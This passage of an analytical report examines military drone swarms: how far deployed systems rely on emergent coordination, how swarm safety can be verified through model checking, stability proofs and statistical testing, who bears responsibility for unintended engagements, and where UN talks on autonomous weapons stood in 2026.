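Israel used Legion-X, a system from the company Elbit, in Gaza in May 2021 to search for Hamas fighters and relay information. The Straits Times calls this the first use of a drone swarm in combat, but adds that it is unclear how the drones communicated. Hälterlein reports Elbit's claim that the system has "adaptive, complex, collective behaviours", which could describe almost any of the five methods. Neither Hälterlein nor The Straits Times gives the number of drones.

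In September 2026, Dstl, Britain's defence research laboratory, reported that the British Army had experimented with eight uncrewed aircraft for eight weeks. The project tested two systems, one from BlueBear, a Saab company, and one from a group led by Applied Intuition. Dstl calls them "collective control" but gives no results and does not explain how the aircraft coordinate. Brigadier Kieran Sheldon defined true swarms as robots "commanded as collaborative groups". By that definition, OFFSET's robots were a true swarm even though a central program gave them their tasks.

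Other recent trials raise the same difficulty. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports that in June 2026 British, American and Australian forces on Salisbury Plain tested software that sent up to six drones to scan chosen areas. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reports flight trials of SwarmMaster, which is meant to let one operator control a group of drones. Khomenko's *Russia Develops Coordinated Drone Swarm System Based on Supercam UAVs* reports that the Russian state corporation Rostec claims to have a system for coordinating groups of Supercam drones.

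A Lockheed Martin demonstration in September 2026 may come closer to self-organisation. The company says a group of defensive drones adjusted its formation as an opposing group changed course, and stayed together when some drones briefly lost contact. Drones that reacted to their neighbours could do this, but so could drones that each received a position from one computer and kept to the last one when the link failed.

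Operators could also give orders by speech instead of through menus and drawings. Software that turns a spoken order into group tasks changes how an operator selects a play, but not how the vehicles carry it out. The order "Search the north side" could start a central assignment, a round of bidding or a self-organised search.

### How much depends on emergence?

The table gives the method that best fits what developers, armed forces and reporters have described.

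| System and date | Vehicles | Human role | Best-fitting method | Account from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perdix, 2016 | 103 | Directs the group as a whole | Shared planning or self-organisation | Department of Defense |
| Legion-X, 2021 | Not given | Not given | Unknown | Elbit, through Hälterlein |
| OFFSET, Northrop, 2021 | 174 | Picks plays and draws areas | Plays with central assignment | *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* |
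| OFFSET, Raytheon, 2021 | 130, plus 30 simulated | Starts prepared plans and picks plays | Plays with central assignment | C4ISRNET and Adams and colleagues |
| V2U, 2025 | 2 to 7 | Disputed | Priority queue based on sight | Long War Journal and The Straits Times |
| Swarmer, 2025 | 3 | Finds the target | Fixed roles | The Straits Times |
| Swarm Forge, 2026 | 3 | Sets the mission | Priority list with reassignment | Chip.pl |
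| British Army trial, 2026 | 8 | Commands the group | Unknown | Dstl |

No one has published, for any of these cases, both the local rules and evidence that they produce the group's behaviour. Vásárhelyi and colleagues published both in 2018 for 30 civilian quadcopters, so the technology for a self-organised flock of that size exists. Armed forces have good reasons to keep their rules secret, and some may have self-organised swarms that outsiders cannot recognise. They also have a reason to avoid self-organised swarms, because a commander can predict the result of assigning search areas more easily than the behaviour of a flock.

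Public evidence suggests that most of what armed forces call swarming depends little on emergence. Detailed technical accounts exist only for the two OFFSET systems, and both relied on people and central software to divide the work. Perdix may be an exception. Even a rough classification of Legion-X and the British aircraft would be a guess, because no one has disclosed what information each vehicle has about the others and which decisions it makes on its own.

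## How can a tuned swarm be shown to stay within limits?

Tuning can make a swarm better at its job without making it safe. In *Towards Dependable Swarms and a New Discipline of Swarm Engineering*, Winfield, Harper and Nembrini (2005) distinguish liveness, which means that the swarm does the right thing, from safety, which means that it never does the wrong thing. Engineers have to establish the two separately. A search swarm that finds every target but sometimes enters a forbidden area has liveness without safety. Safety alone is not enough either, because a swarm that never leaves the ground is safe but does no useful work.

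The three researchers argue that swarms should, in principle, be no harder to validate than other complex systems, partly because each robot has few rules, which makes its possible faults easier to analyse. But in a later paper, *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, they say that proving safety is probably the hardest part of the work and that most of the tools needed to assure a swarm did not yet exist.

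### Listing what could go wrong

Before anyone can show that a swarm never does the wrong thing, they have to list the wrong things it could do. Winfield, Harper and Nembrini did this for a swarm that surrounds an object, such as a container leaking chemicals. They listed six faults that a robot could have and five tasks the swarm had to perform, including staying together and avoiding obstacles. They then worked out how each fault would affect each task.

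Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm, nine had a minor effect and six had a serious one. In all six serious cases, a faulty robot held back the others, as in Bjerknes and Winfield's trials. A complete breakdown of one robot was the least serious fault.

However, this ranking measures harm to the swarm's task. Robots getting lost or hitting obstacles rank as minor effects, but these could be the worst outcomes if the robots carry weapons or work near people. The analysis also does not cover combinations of different types of fault.

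Design errors need a separate analysis. The three researchers say that a swarm-level design error can only be a mistake in the description of what the swarm should do, because no program contains the group behaviour. This leaves out bad tuning, where the description is correct and every robot follows its program perfectly, but the chosen parameter values can still produce the wrong group behaviour.

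### Checking every possible path

A simulation follows one course of events at a time, while model checking examines every course of events possible in a simplified model with a finite number of states. An engineer writes the required property in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, and software searches for a sequence of events that violates it. If one exists, the software returns it as a counterexample.

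*Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) applies this method to the alpha algorithm, a rule for keeping a swarm together by radio. A robot drives forward while it detects at least α other robots. If the number falls below α, it turns round, and when it regains contact it turns in a random direction.

In their model, each robot occupies one square of a grid, faces one of four directions and is in one of two modes, "forward" or "coherence" (trying to rejoin the others). The required property was:

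always (at some later time (the robot is in contact))

A robot may therefore lose contact, but it always reconnects eventually. This guarantee is a liveness property. A safety property would take the form "never (two robots are in the same square)".

On a grid of five by five squares, a robot has 25 × 4 × 2 = 200 possible states. Each additional robot multiplies the number of possible swarm states by 200, so two robots have 40,000, three have 8 million, four would have 1.6 billion, and ten about 10²³. Dixon and colleagues could check only two or three robots, and some of the three-robot cases took more than an hour on a desktop computer. Faster computers alone can't make up for this growth.

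When all the robots moved at the same time, every case with two robots passed and every case with three failed. In one counterexample, two robots travel north together while a third, beside them, travels south. The third robot loses contact after one step and turns round, but it is now two squares behind the others and its radio range is only one square. All three move at the same speed, so it never catches up. The first two are still in contact with each other, so they do not turn back.

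Dixon and colleagues tried doubling the radio range and raising α from 1 to 2, but every three-robot case still failed. Julien Nembrini, who had already found this flaw, had to change the rule. In the improved version, a robot that loses contact with another turns back if too few of its remaining neighbours can detect the missing one. Model checking can therefore show a designer that a problem needs a new rule instead of more tuning.

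The results also depend on how the model times the robots' moves. When the robots took turns to move, even the two-robot cases failed. Dixon and colleagues discounted these failures because the real robots check their connections several times per movement step, so two robots that lose each other react almost simultaneously. This is a good reason, but it limits the successful two-robot result to robots that react this quickly.

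### Checking larger swarms

Researchers leave details out of the model so that they can check larger swarms. Dixon and colleagues describe an earlier study that recorded only how many robots were in each mode, such as searching or resting. A swarm of 100 robots with five possible modes each has about 8 × 10⁶⁹ combinations if the software tracks every robot, but only about 4.6 million if it counts the robots in each mode. That study also left out the robots' positions, so a model like this can't show that a swarm stays inside a boundary.

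Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, verify swarms without fixing the number of robots. Their software follows a few robots individually and, for the rest, records only which states contain at least one robot. If a property holds in this model, it holds for every larger swarm.

A failed check is inconclusive because the model allows some events that could not happen in a real swarm. In the model, for example, robots can keep leaving a square forever even if none arrive, because the model does not record how many are there. An engineer who gets a counterexample has to find out whether a real swarm could produce it.

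Other studies are narrower. In *Probabilistic Verification of an Ant-Based Swarming Algorithm*, Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt calculated probabilities for flying vehicles searching for a target, to complement simulation results. RoboStar's *alpha algorithm* is a detailed check of a single robot running the rule that Dixon and colleagues studied. It can reveal errors in the robot's program, but not the flaw that strands a third robot, because that flaw arises only in a group.

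### Proving that a group settles

A stability proof shows mathematically that a group will reach a certain state and return to it after a disturbance. It does not require listing every possible state, so it can cover continuous movement and sometimes any number of robots. The usual method, named after Aleksandr Lyapunov, is to find a quantity that is zero in the desired state, positive in every other state, and always decreasing until the group reaches the desired state.

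Suppose two robots should be a distance R apart and correct their gap d at this rate:

rate of change of d = −k × (d − R)

The falling quantity can be V = (d − R)², which changes at a rate of −2k(d − R)². If k is positive, this rate is negative whenever the gap d differs from R, so the gap approaches R from any starting value.

This proof covers every positive k, but only if the robots react instantly. If they react late, a strong correction can cause growing oscillations. Proofs need to be based on conditions that engineers can measure on the real robots, such as a maximum delay.

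Punzo (2013), in *Verifiable Swarm Engineering with Limited Communication*, used such methods for robots that attract and repel one another through artificial forces. One result is that the swarm's network must be connected if each robot has two-way links with at least half as many robots as the swarm contains. If the network were split in two, the smaller part would contain at most half the robots, so a robot in it would have too few others to link with.

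For 100 robots, this condition requires 50 links each. In the random layouts described earlier, one large group formed at an average of about 4.5 links per robot. Guaranteeing against the worst case can therefore require far more links than a swarm usually needs.

A stable group may also settle into an unwanted shape. Punzo tested five wheeled robots that formed a pentagon when all their forces were equal. When one robot repelled the others less strongly, the group formed a cross with that robot in the centre. Both formations are stable, so proving that the robots will settle does not prove that they will form a pentagon.

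### Counting runs without a failure

Engineers can simulate larger and more realistic swarms than they can check exhaustively, but only a sample of the possible runs. If each run has a probability p of failure and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a swarm has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure, and a smaller chance if the rate is higher. After 3,000 runs with no failures, testers can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1 in 1,000. When no runs fail, the upper limit at this confidence level is about 3 divided by the number of runs. If one run fails, testers need about 4,740 runs in total to establish the same limit at the same confidence.

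The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure would do and how often the swarm operates. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure in 500 missions is 39 per cent. To support a limit of 1 in a million, testers need 3 million runs without a failure, which would take more than 11 years on a single real swarm at two minutes per run.

The runs also have to be independent. Suppose testers run the swarm 100 times on each of 30 maps. If the map largely determines whether the swarm fails, they have in effect tested 30 cases rather than 3,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate is closer to 1 in 10.

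The limit also applies only to the conditions that the testers sampled. Suppose the swarm always fails in strong winds, which occur on 2 per cent of real missions but in none of the simulations. It could complete all 3,000 simulated runs and still fail on one real mission in 50. An opponent makes this problem worse by looking for the conditions in which the swarm fails. Tests can also be misleading near a phase transition. Because of the reality gap, a limit calculated in simulation does not automatically apply to physical robots.

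### Limits that tuning cannot override

Designers can also restrict what each robot may do, whatever its rules and parameters, by placing a separate program between the tuned rule and the motors. This program blocks or replaces any movement command from the rule that would take the robot across a boundary or too close to another robot. It can also end the mission at a set time or on an abort command. Operators can retune the swarm but cannot change these limits during a mission.

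Hard limits need a margin, because a robot cannot stop instantly:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A drone that flies at 8 metres per second, reacts in half a second and slows down by 4 metres per second every second needs 12 metres to stop. The limiting program must therefore trigger the stop at least 12 metres before the boundary, and earlier still if the drone can't measure its position exactly. If an operator raises the speed to 12 metres per second, the stopping distance doubles to 24 metres. The program has to calculate the margin from the actual speed, because with a fixed margin, a change to one parameter could let the drone cross the boundary even though the limit itself had not changed.

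Limits can conflict. A drone between the boundary and an approaching neighbour may be unable to keep its distance from both, so designers have to decide which limit takes priority. Limits also affect group behaviour, because robots that keep stopping to keep their distance can jam a narrow passage. So engineers have to test the swarm with the limiting program running, even if they have already tested the tuned rules without it.

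An abort command must trigger an action that is safe for each robot. A ground robot can switch off its motors, but a drone that did so would fall. The command might also not arrive, so designers can make the robots stop unless they regularly receive permission to continue. But such a swarm can't keep working without a radio link.

### When every robot obeys but the group does harm

If no robot leaves an area, the swarm doesn't leave it either. Limiting each robot also ensures that the swarm follows other rules of this kind, which forbid every robot from doing a certain thing. Individual limits may not be enough when the harm depends on the number or arrangement of the robots.

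Robots that each obey their own limits can still block a road together. Suppose ground robots half a metre wide must keep their centres at least 2 metres apart. Four of them can stand in a row across a road 7 metres wide, leaving gaps of 1.5 metres, too narrow for most cars. Each may have stopped to avoid a collision. Winfield and colleagues identify this risk in their 2025 paper on ethical governance, using the example of delivery robots that could block a hospital entrance even though each one stops safely.

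A limit on numbers requires information about other robots. If at most ten may enter an area and nine are inside, two robots at different entrances may each detect the free place and enter at the same time. Designers can avoid this by giving out ten permits before the mission and making every robot without one stay outside. This works even if the radios fail, and engineers can check the limit one robot at a time. However, the swarm loses some of its ability to reorganise itself, because no other robot can use the place of a permit holder that breaks down.

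### From evidence to approval

No single method covers the robots, the group and the surroundings, so engineers need a procedure for combining the evidence. *A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) proposes ten questions for engineers to answer before they deploy a swarm. The first four concern ethics, the law, how to analyse failures, and how users can prevent unwanted behaviour. The other six cover three kinds of risk, first for single robots and then for the whole swarm.

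Hunt and Hauert illustrate the questions with an imaginary swarm of 100 small floating robots that light up to show pollution in a harbour:

| Risk | Single robot | Whole swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | A bird or fish swallows it | The robots gather in one place and damage boats |
| Harmful behaviour | It shows unreliable colours and alarms people | The swarm misses pollution or raises a false alarm |
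| Security | Someone reprograms it | Someone adds robots with false readings |

The paired questions can reveal conflicts between safeguards. In this example, an abort message sends all the robots to one part of the harbour for collection, but another safeguard is supposed to stop them from crowding together. The designers would need a way to collect the robots without crowding them.

Hunt and Hauert call their checklist preliminary, and it does not specify how much evidence is enough. For dangerous pollutants, they ask for either formal verification or thorough testing of the swarm's behaviour. They cite a study by Dixon and colleagues for formal verification, but its method could handle only three robots. A swarm of 100 would therefore need a more abstract model or extensive testing.

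AERoS (Assurance of Emergent Behaviour in Autonomous Robotic Swarms), which Abeywickrama and colleagues published in 2023, is a more detailed procedure that adapts an existing machine-learning assurance method for swarms. Engineers define the swarm's task and surroundings, derive safety requirements, and collect evidence as they design, verify and deploy the group behaviour. The result is a safety case, a written argument that links each claim about safety to the evidence for it. The researchers worked through the procedure for robots that run a public cloakroom, which is a much more orderly setting than a battlefield.

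Winfield and colleagues add formal tests after the design team considers its work complete, including simulations, trials with real robots and their operators, and verification of both the individual robots and the swarm. If the design fails, the team changes it. If a later review of the risks leads to design changes, the team must repeat the tests and the review. During early operation, a governance board watches the swarm closely and decides when to relax its supervision, based on how often unexpected behaviour occurs. The operators need a way to remove the whole swarm after a serious accident.

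The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires rigorous verification of hardware and software, and realistic tests against opponents who adapt. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must complete their engagements within the time and area that commanders and operators intend. If they cannot, they must stop or ask an operator for further input. The directive sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of test runs, so officials must judge when the evidence is sufficient.

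### What to test again after one change

The directive also requires new tests when a weapon system changes after its initial operational testing. Testers have to confirm that critical safety features still work, and look for new operating states and changes in how the system moves between states. In a swarm, they have to check the group's behaviour as well as the software, because a new parameter value can turn a circling group into a travelling one without adding any state to a robot's program.

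Some earlier evidence remains valid after a parameter change, and some does not:

| Earlier evidence | What to do after the change |
|---|---|
| Checks of one robot's program | Repeat those that involve the parameter |
| Margins for hard limits | Recalculate them if speed, braking or reaction time changes |
| Model checking | Run it again with the new value |
| Stability proof | Confirm that the new value meets its conditions |
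| Simulated runs without failures | Start the count again from zero |
| Trials with real robots | Repeat a sample, including the change itself during a run |

The count restarts because the earlier runs tested a different group behaviour. Testers can reuse those runs only if they have a separate reason to believe that the change makes no difference, such as Spears and colleagues' finding that raising the force constant above a certain value has no effect.

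Testing a whole range of values in advance can still miss values that make the swarm fail. Suppose testers choose a random value from the permitted range for each of 3,000 runs, and the swarm always fails within a band that covers 0.05 per cent of the range. The chance that no run falls in that band is 22 per cent. The average failure rate across the range is low, but the swarm will fail every time an operator chooses a value in the band.

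Approving a short list of complete settings is more practical. Testing five settings at 3,000 runs each takes 15,000 runs. The 20 possible switches from one setting to another also need testing, because hysteresis or a partly received update may cause trouble even when both settings are safe. At 3,000 runs each, the switches add 60,000 runs. If each run takes 10 seconds, one computer could finish all 75,000 in about nine days.

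## Which risks remain, and who answers for them?

A swarm that has passed all 75,000 runs can still harm people its operators never meant to attack. The runs test how the group moves and whether it stays within its limits. They provide much less evidence about how well the robots recognise what they see, whether they all share a hidden flaw, and how the swarm will behave when it meets an opposing swarm.

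### Unintended engagements

An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that the human operators did not mean to attack. According to Hälterlein, a swarm can cause one when its robots affect one another in unexpected ways, when an operator's command has side effects, or when the swarm meets conditions its designers did not foresee.

Recognition errors can also cause an unintended engagement, even when the swarm moves well. Suppose a swarm examines 1,000 vehicles, ten of them military, and its software classifies 99 per cent of each kind correctly. It will recognise about ten military vehicles and mistake about ten civilian ones for military, so about half the vehicles it reports as military are civilian. If better tuning lets the swarm search twice as much ground with the same mix of traffic, it will misidentify twice as many civilian vehicles.

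Robots that share information can spread one robot's mistake. In *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) warn of error cascades, in which one drone's malfunction changes the behaviour of others or of the whole swarm. Suppose a swarm reports a vehicle as military only when three robots agree. If each robot misjudges 1 per cent of civilian vehicles and they judge independently, all three will be wrong about one civilian vehicle in a million. If two of them adopt the first robot's judgement, the error rate is one in 100, but the operator still sees three robots in agreement.

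A swarm can also kill civilians after the fighting is over. Some robots are likely to be shot down, and any unexploded munitions on board would remain on the battlefield (Verbruggen, 2019, *The Question of Swarms Control*).

### When every robot has the same flaw

Robots in a swarm often have the same software, sensors and parameter values, so they may all make the same mistake at once. An average error rate does not measure this risk.

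If each of 100 robots makes a serious error in 1 per cent of missions, independently of the others, the expected number of errors is 100 × 0.01, or one per mission. If the robots instead share a flaw that some condition, such as low sunlight, triggers in 1 per cent of missions, the average is still one error per mission, but all 100 errors occur in the same mission.

| | Independent errors | Shared flaw |
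|---|---|---|
| Average errors per mission | 1 | 1 |
| Missions without an error | 37% | 99% |
| Missions with five or more errors | 0.3% | 1% |
| Missions in which all 100 robots err | Practically none | 1% |

The shared flaw is more dangerous and also harder to find. In 50 test missions, testers would see about 50 independent errors but would have a 60 per cent chance of never seeing the shared flaw.

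Using different designs reduces the risk that all the robots in a swarm will err together, whereas adding robots or making them check one another does not help if they all have the same flaw. Suppose half of a swarm's 100 robots have one kind of recognition software and half have another, and each kind has its own flaw that appears independently in 1 per cent of missions. All 100 robots will err together in only one mission in 10,000, but 50 of them will err in about 2 per cent of missions, so failures are usually smaller but more frequent than in a uniform swarm. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for UNIDIR, notes that mixed swarms are said to be harder to build than uniform ones.

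Retuning can introduce a shared flaw during a mission, because a bad parameter value reaches every robot that receives the update. But because the robots are uniform, the same correction works for the whole swarm once engineers understand the flaw.

### When opposing swarms meet

Verbruggen considers emergent behaviour especially hard to control when two emergent swarms interact. Each side can test its own swarm, but neither knows the other's rules and parameters.

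A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose two countries patrol a shared border with unarmed swarms. Each swarm keeps ten robots there and adds more in response to the other side:

own robots at the border = 10 + r × opposing robots

If r is 0.5 on both sides, the numbers settle at 20 robots each. If r is 0.9, they settle at 100 each. If r is 1 or more, both sides keep sending robots until they have none left.

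When two opposing swarms have different values of r, the outcome depends on the product of those values. With 50 robots on each side, a swarm with an r of 0.8 is stable against a copy of itself. Against a swarm with an r of 1.5, the product is 1.2 and the build-up does not stop. The designers of the first swarm could have tested it thoroughly against a copy of itself without discovering this.

People may also misread a swarm's movements. Verbruggen argues that if operators struggle to understand the state of their own swarm, an adversary will find it even harder. A surveillance swarm that strays into foreign airspace could look like an attack, and the other side probably can't tell whether it is armed. Robots that bunch together to restore radio contact might seem to be preparing an assault.

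The argument for this danger is theoretical, with no measurements of such encounters to support it, and few of today's military systems seem to rely on emergence. A cap on how many robots a swarm may send without a commander's approval would stop the growth seen in the model and give people time to talk. It would not prevent a misunderstanding about the robots already there.

### Do rules set in advance count as human control?

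International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. Because these duties fall on people, many states want "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, but Verbruggen found no agreement on what that means. Russia and the United States have opposed making the phrase the focus of international talks. US policy refers instead to "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

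In a swarm with only local rules, people make many of their decisions before launch, by setting limits, rules and parameter values. According to Hälterlein, some supporters of autonomous weapons, including representatives of states, think a weapon that nobody supervises can still be lawful if a person has defined beforehand, by specific criteria, which kinds of object it may attack.

Existing weapons lend this position some support. Kayser and Pletsch note that automatic air defence systems such as Phalanx and Goalkeeper have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer weapons. But these systems have advantages that a swarm moving through a town lacks: they stay in one place, their users are nearby, and they respond to incoming projectiles.

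It also matters who sets the rules and when. Verbruggen compares two American air defence systems. Commanders of the naval Aegis system write rules for each mission, so it can reflect their intentions more closely than the land-based Patriot, whose operators choose from modes that others have programmed. Patriot largely reflects the intentions of its designers and testers, and a swarm with a library of ready-made behaviours is more like Patriot.

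Hälterlein objects that prior definition cannot control an emergent swarm, because the robots' interactions also determine how it carries out the mission. He relies partly on Ilachinski's overly broad claim that every change has an uncertain effect. Defenders of prior definition can also reply that hard limits on area and time confine a swarm whatever pattern it forms.

That is a good reply about where and when the swarm operates, but it does not settle whether an attack is still lawful when it happens. Suppose civilians enter an area at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that some have entered t minutes after the commander last checked is

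1 − e^(−t/120)

If civilians enter an area at random, on average once every two hours, the chance that at least one has entered is 8 per cent after ten minutes and 63 per cent after two hours. Rules set in advance are therefore easier to defend for a short mission in a small, well-observed area than for a long search of a town. Even then, a commander would need evidence that few civilians are likely to arrive, and a way to avoid harming those who do.

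### Is the power to abort enough?

Many states, including the United States, place more emphasis on a human "on the loop", who sets the purpose of the mission and can abort it at any time but does not make the tactical decisions. This is useful for swarms because the supervisor can stop a dangerous pattern without having predicted it.

The supervisor still has to notice the danger, understand it and get the command through in time. Delays, lost messages and partial information can prevent this, and Verbruggen cites researchers who think it may be difficult to abort a mission once a swarm starts to behave dangerously. Kayser and Pletsch add that a swarm may require several legal and moral judgements in a short time. If it identifies 20 possible targets in five minutes, one person has 15 seconds to judge each, and failing to decide in that time in effect allows the attack.

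Reversing the default would remove that problem. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the example of a person who chooses a target and authorises the whole swarm to engage it, while the robots decide among themselves which of them will act. The robots can then coordinate by local rules, but a person still decides whether to use force.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli argue that people can keep control of machines that interact with each other. They say people can influence a swarm through the orders they give, the design that determines which robots receive those orders, and the method the robots use to coordinate. A commander might send an order to one robot, to several squad leaders or to the whole group.

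Requiring approval slows the swarm, and the requirement fails if the swarm loses contact, unless the robots then hold back from using force. Armed forces that want swarms for speed or for use under jamming may not accept these limits. Requiring approval is still a stronger form of control than a right to abort, because a missed message prevents an attack instead of letting it continue. However, a tired operator can approve 20 targets without examining any of them.

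### What if nobody can foresee the group's behaviour?

Kayser and Pletsch argue that neither limits set in advance nor supervision is enough unless the user can predict and explain the effects of an attack. They say the user must understand how the weapon works, know the setting it will operate in, and be able to limit what it does.

They do not expect users to understand every technical detail. A driver can control a car without knowing how its engine burns fuel, but has to know what the pedals do. They propose limiting a swarm's number of robots and targets, the area and duration of its mission, and the behaviour of individual robots. If emergent behaviour remains unpredictable despite these limits, they want states to prohibit the swarm.

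The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that a human controller should keep a malfunction from harming civilians, be able to answer for the outcome, and ensure that a moral agent decides on the use of force. A controller who cannot tell normal swarm behaviour from a malfunction is poorly placed to do any of this.

A defender of swarms could say that this standard applies to the shape of the group when it should apply to the effects of the attack. Commanders don't predict every soldier's movements either. If the user can show that the chance of harm to civilians is low, it may not matter which robot goes where.

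This reply is a good argument against banning all emergent behaviour. Some emergent changes are predictable, such as the break-up of clusters in Spears and colleagues' simulations, although Kayser and Pletsch suggest that unpredictability may be inherent in emergence. The reply is less convincing for an armed swarm facing an opponent, because the successful forecasts come from simple models with no opponent. Verbruggen also considers the problem unsolved, though not fundamentally insoluble. For now, a rule that requires evidence of a swarm's effects on people under realistic conditions is easier to justify than a blanket ban or trust in the designers.

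### Is control shared with the swarm?

Hälterlein thinks that control in a human–swarm team comes from the whole network, of which the commander is one part. In the teams that armed forces are planning, the swarm's reports shape the commander's next order, which in turn changes what the robots do and report. Hälterlein therefore thinks debates about human control are wrong to start by treating the human as the controller and the swarm as the thing controlled, or the swarm as autonomous and the human as absent.

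He concludes that laws built around individual control and responsibility do not fit such a team. If investigators look only at whether a person had meaningful control, or only at how autonomous the machines were, they will miss the interaction that produced the harm. He wants lawyers to find ways to govern people and machines together, without abandoning legal limits or excusing swarms that break the law. He does not say what the new rules should be.

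The idea that an operator and a swarm share control is persuasive as a description of how people operate swarms. In the experiments on neglect benevolence, neither the operator's commands nor the robots' rules alone explained how well the group held together. But sharing control does not make the swarm share legal responsibility, because something can contribute to an event without being able to answer for it. A swarm cannot explain its reasons to a court, compensate a family or be deterred by punishment.

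Military decisions were shared among many people long before robot swarms. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe how a specialist who proposes one target and leaves out others narrows the commander's choice. They quote the political scientist Neta Crawford, who suggests that the causes of many civilian deaths may lie in the organisation, even though individuals fire the weapons. Lawyers therefore already have to deal with harm that no single person fully controlled.

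Hälterlein's criticism applies best to individual criminal guilt, which usually depends on what a person intended or knew. If harm arises from an interaction that nobody foresaw, there may be no guilty individual. That is a reason to give people clear duties before a swarm is used and to make the state answer for the result.

### How responsibility divides

Suppose a swarm attacks a civilian lorry. Investigators find that a new parameter value had brought the robots closer together, so they exchanged more reports, and one robot's mistake spread to the rest. Although the value was within the permitted range and every robot followed its program, several people may have failed in their duties.

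The designer chose the permitted range and the rule for sharing reports. The designer is at fault if they knew, or should have found out, that close spacing could spread mistakes, and neither changed the rule nor warned the users. Showing that each robot worked as intended would be no defence, because the designer's job included how the robots behaved as a group.

Testers must find out whether the approved settings are safe in the conditions where the force intends to use them. Someone who approves a new parameter value after tests on an empty range would share the blame if the swarm then carried out an attack on a busy road. But testers cannot find every fault, so they should not be held responsible for one that a sound test programme would probably have missed.

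The commander, who decided to use this swarm with this setting on this road, would bear much of the responsibility if the tester had warned against using it near civilian traffic. The commander would be much harder to blame if the display showed no fault and the approval covered such roads. Verbruggen worries about this second case, in which an operator has to answer for a weapon they struggle to control. She also warns of the opposite danger, that people who use many networked machines at once will feel less responsible for what happens.

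Kayser and Pletsch point out that a weapon has several "users", including intelligence officers, legal advisers, commanders and operators. They want each user to be able to make a legal and moral judgement and to remain accountable for their own part. This is fairer than placing all the responsibility on the last person in the chain, but it works only if each person's duties are clear in advance, because otherwise they can all blame someone else.

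The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no court convicts anyone. It also decides whether to buy the swarm, how much testing to pay for and when to withdraw it. International law requires states to review the legality of new weapons during development, but Verbruggen reports that many states lack adequate review procedures. For a swarm, the review has to cover the group as well as each robot.

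Assigning responsibility depends on records. To reconstruct the attack on the lorry, investigators would need to know which setting each robot had, what it sensed and which messages it received. The records of any robot destroyed in the attack would be lost unless it had already sent copies. A state that fields a swarm without such records makes it harder to hold anyone, including itself, responsible.

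### Where the UN talks stand

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, ended without progress after Japan, the United States and others blocked moves towards binding rules.

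A group of government experts then spent 2024 to 2026 drafting the elements of a possible agreement, and support for negotiations grew during this work. In September 2025, the international campaign Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that 42 states were ready to negotiate from the group's draft. By August 2026, it counted more than 70 (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

According to a United Nations transcript, the experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. They agreed on a set of elements but did not decide whether the eventual agreement should be binding. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that the text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the result.

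The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also led to several formal meetings being cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

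The parties reached a compromise on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts now has two years to develop an international instrument and recommend its legal status. A binding protocol remains possible, but nobody has promised one. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

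The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules, which 163 states had called for in a General Assembly committee the month before. Some observers and former military officials think states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Such a process would not need consensus, but the countries that make many of the weapons could stay out.

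Swarms have received little attention in these talks. According to the chair's summary of a 2016 expert meeting, cited by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, interaction between swarms could make autonomous weapons less predictable, and it was unclear how people could maintain meaningful control over the use of force by swarms. In 2019 Verbruggen found that delegates had mentioned swarms only incidentally, and she urged the EU to raise them in more depth. News reports on the November 2026 mandate describe it as covering lethal autonomous weapons in general and do not mention swarms.

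General rules could still apply to swarms. The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, which would cover unpredictable swarms even if it didn't mention them. But before the experts' session in March 2026, Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group, reported complaints that the draft had dropped earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. Restoring that language could matter more for swarms than adding a separate article about them.

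The negotiators would also have to decide whether "the system" means each robot or the whole group. If it means each robot, a swarm could comply and still do harm as a group. Kayser and Pletsch's proposed limits on the number of robots and targets would address part of this problem because they apply to the group.
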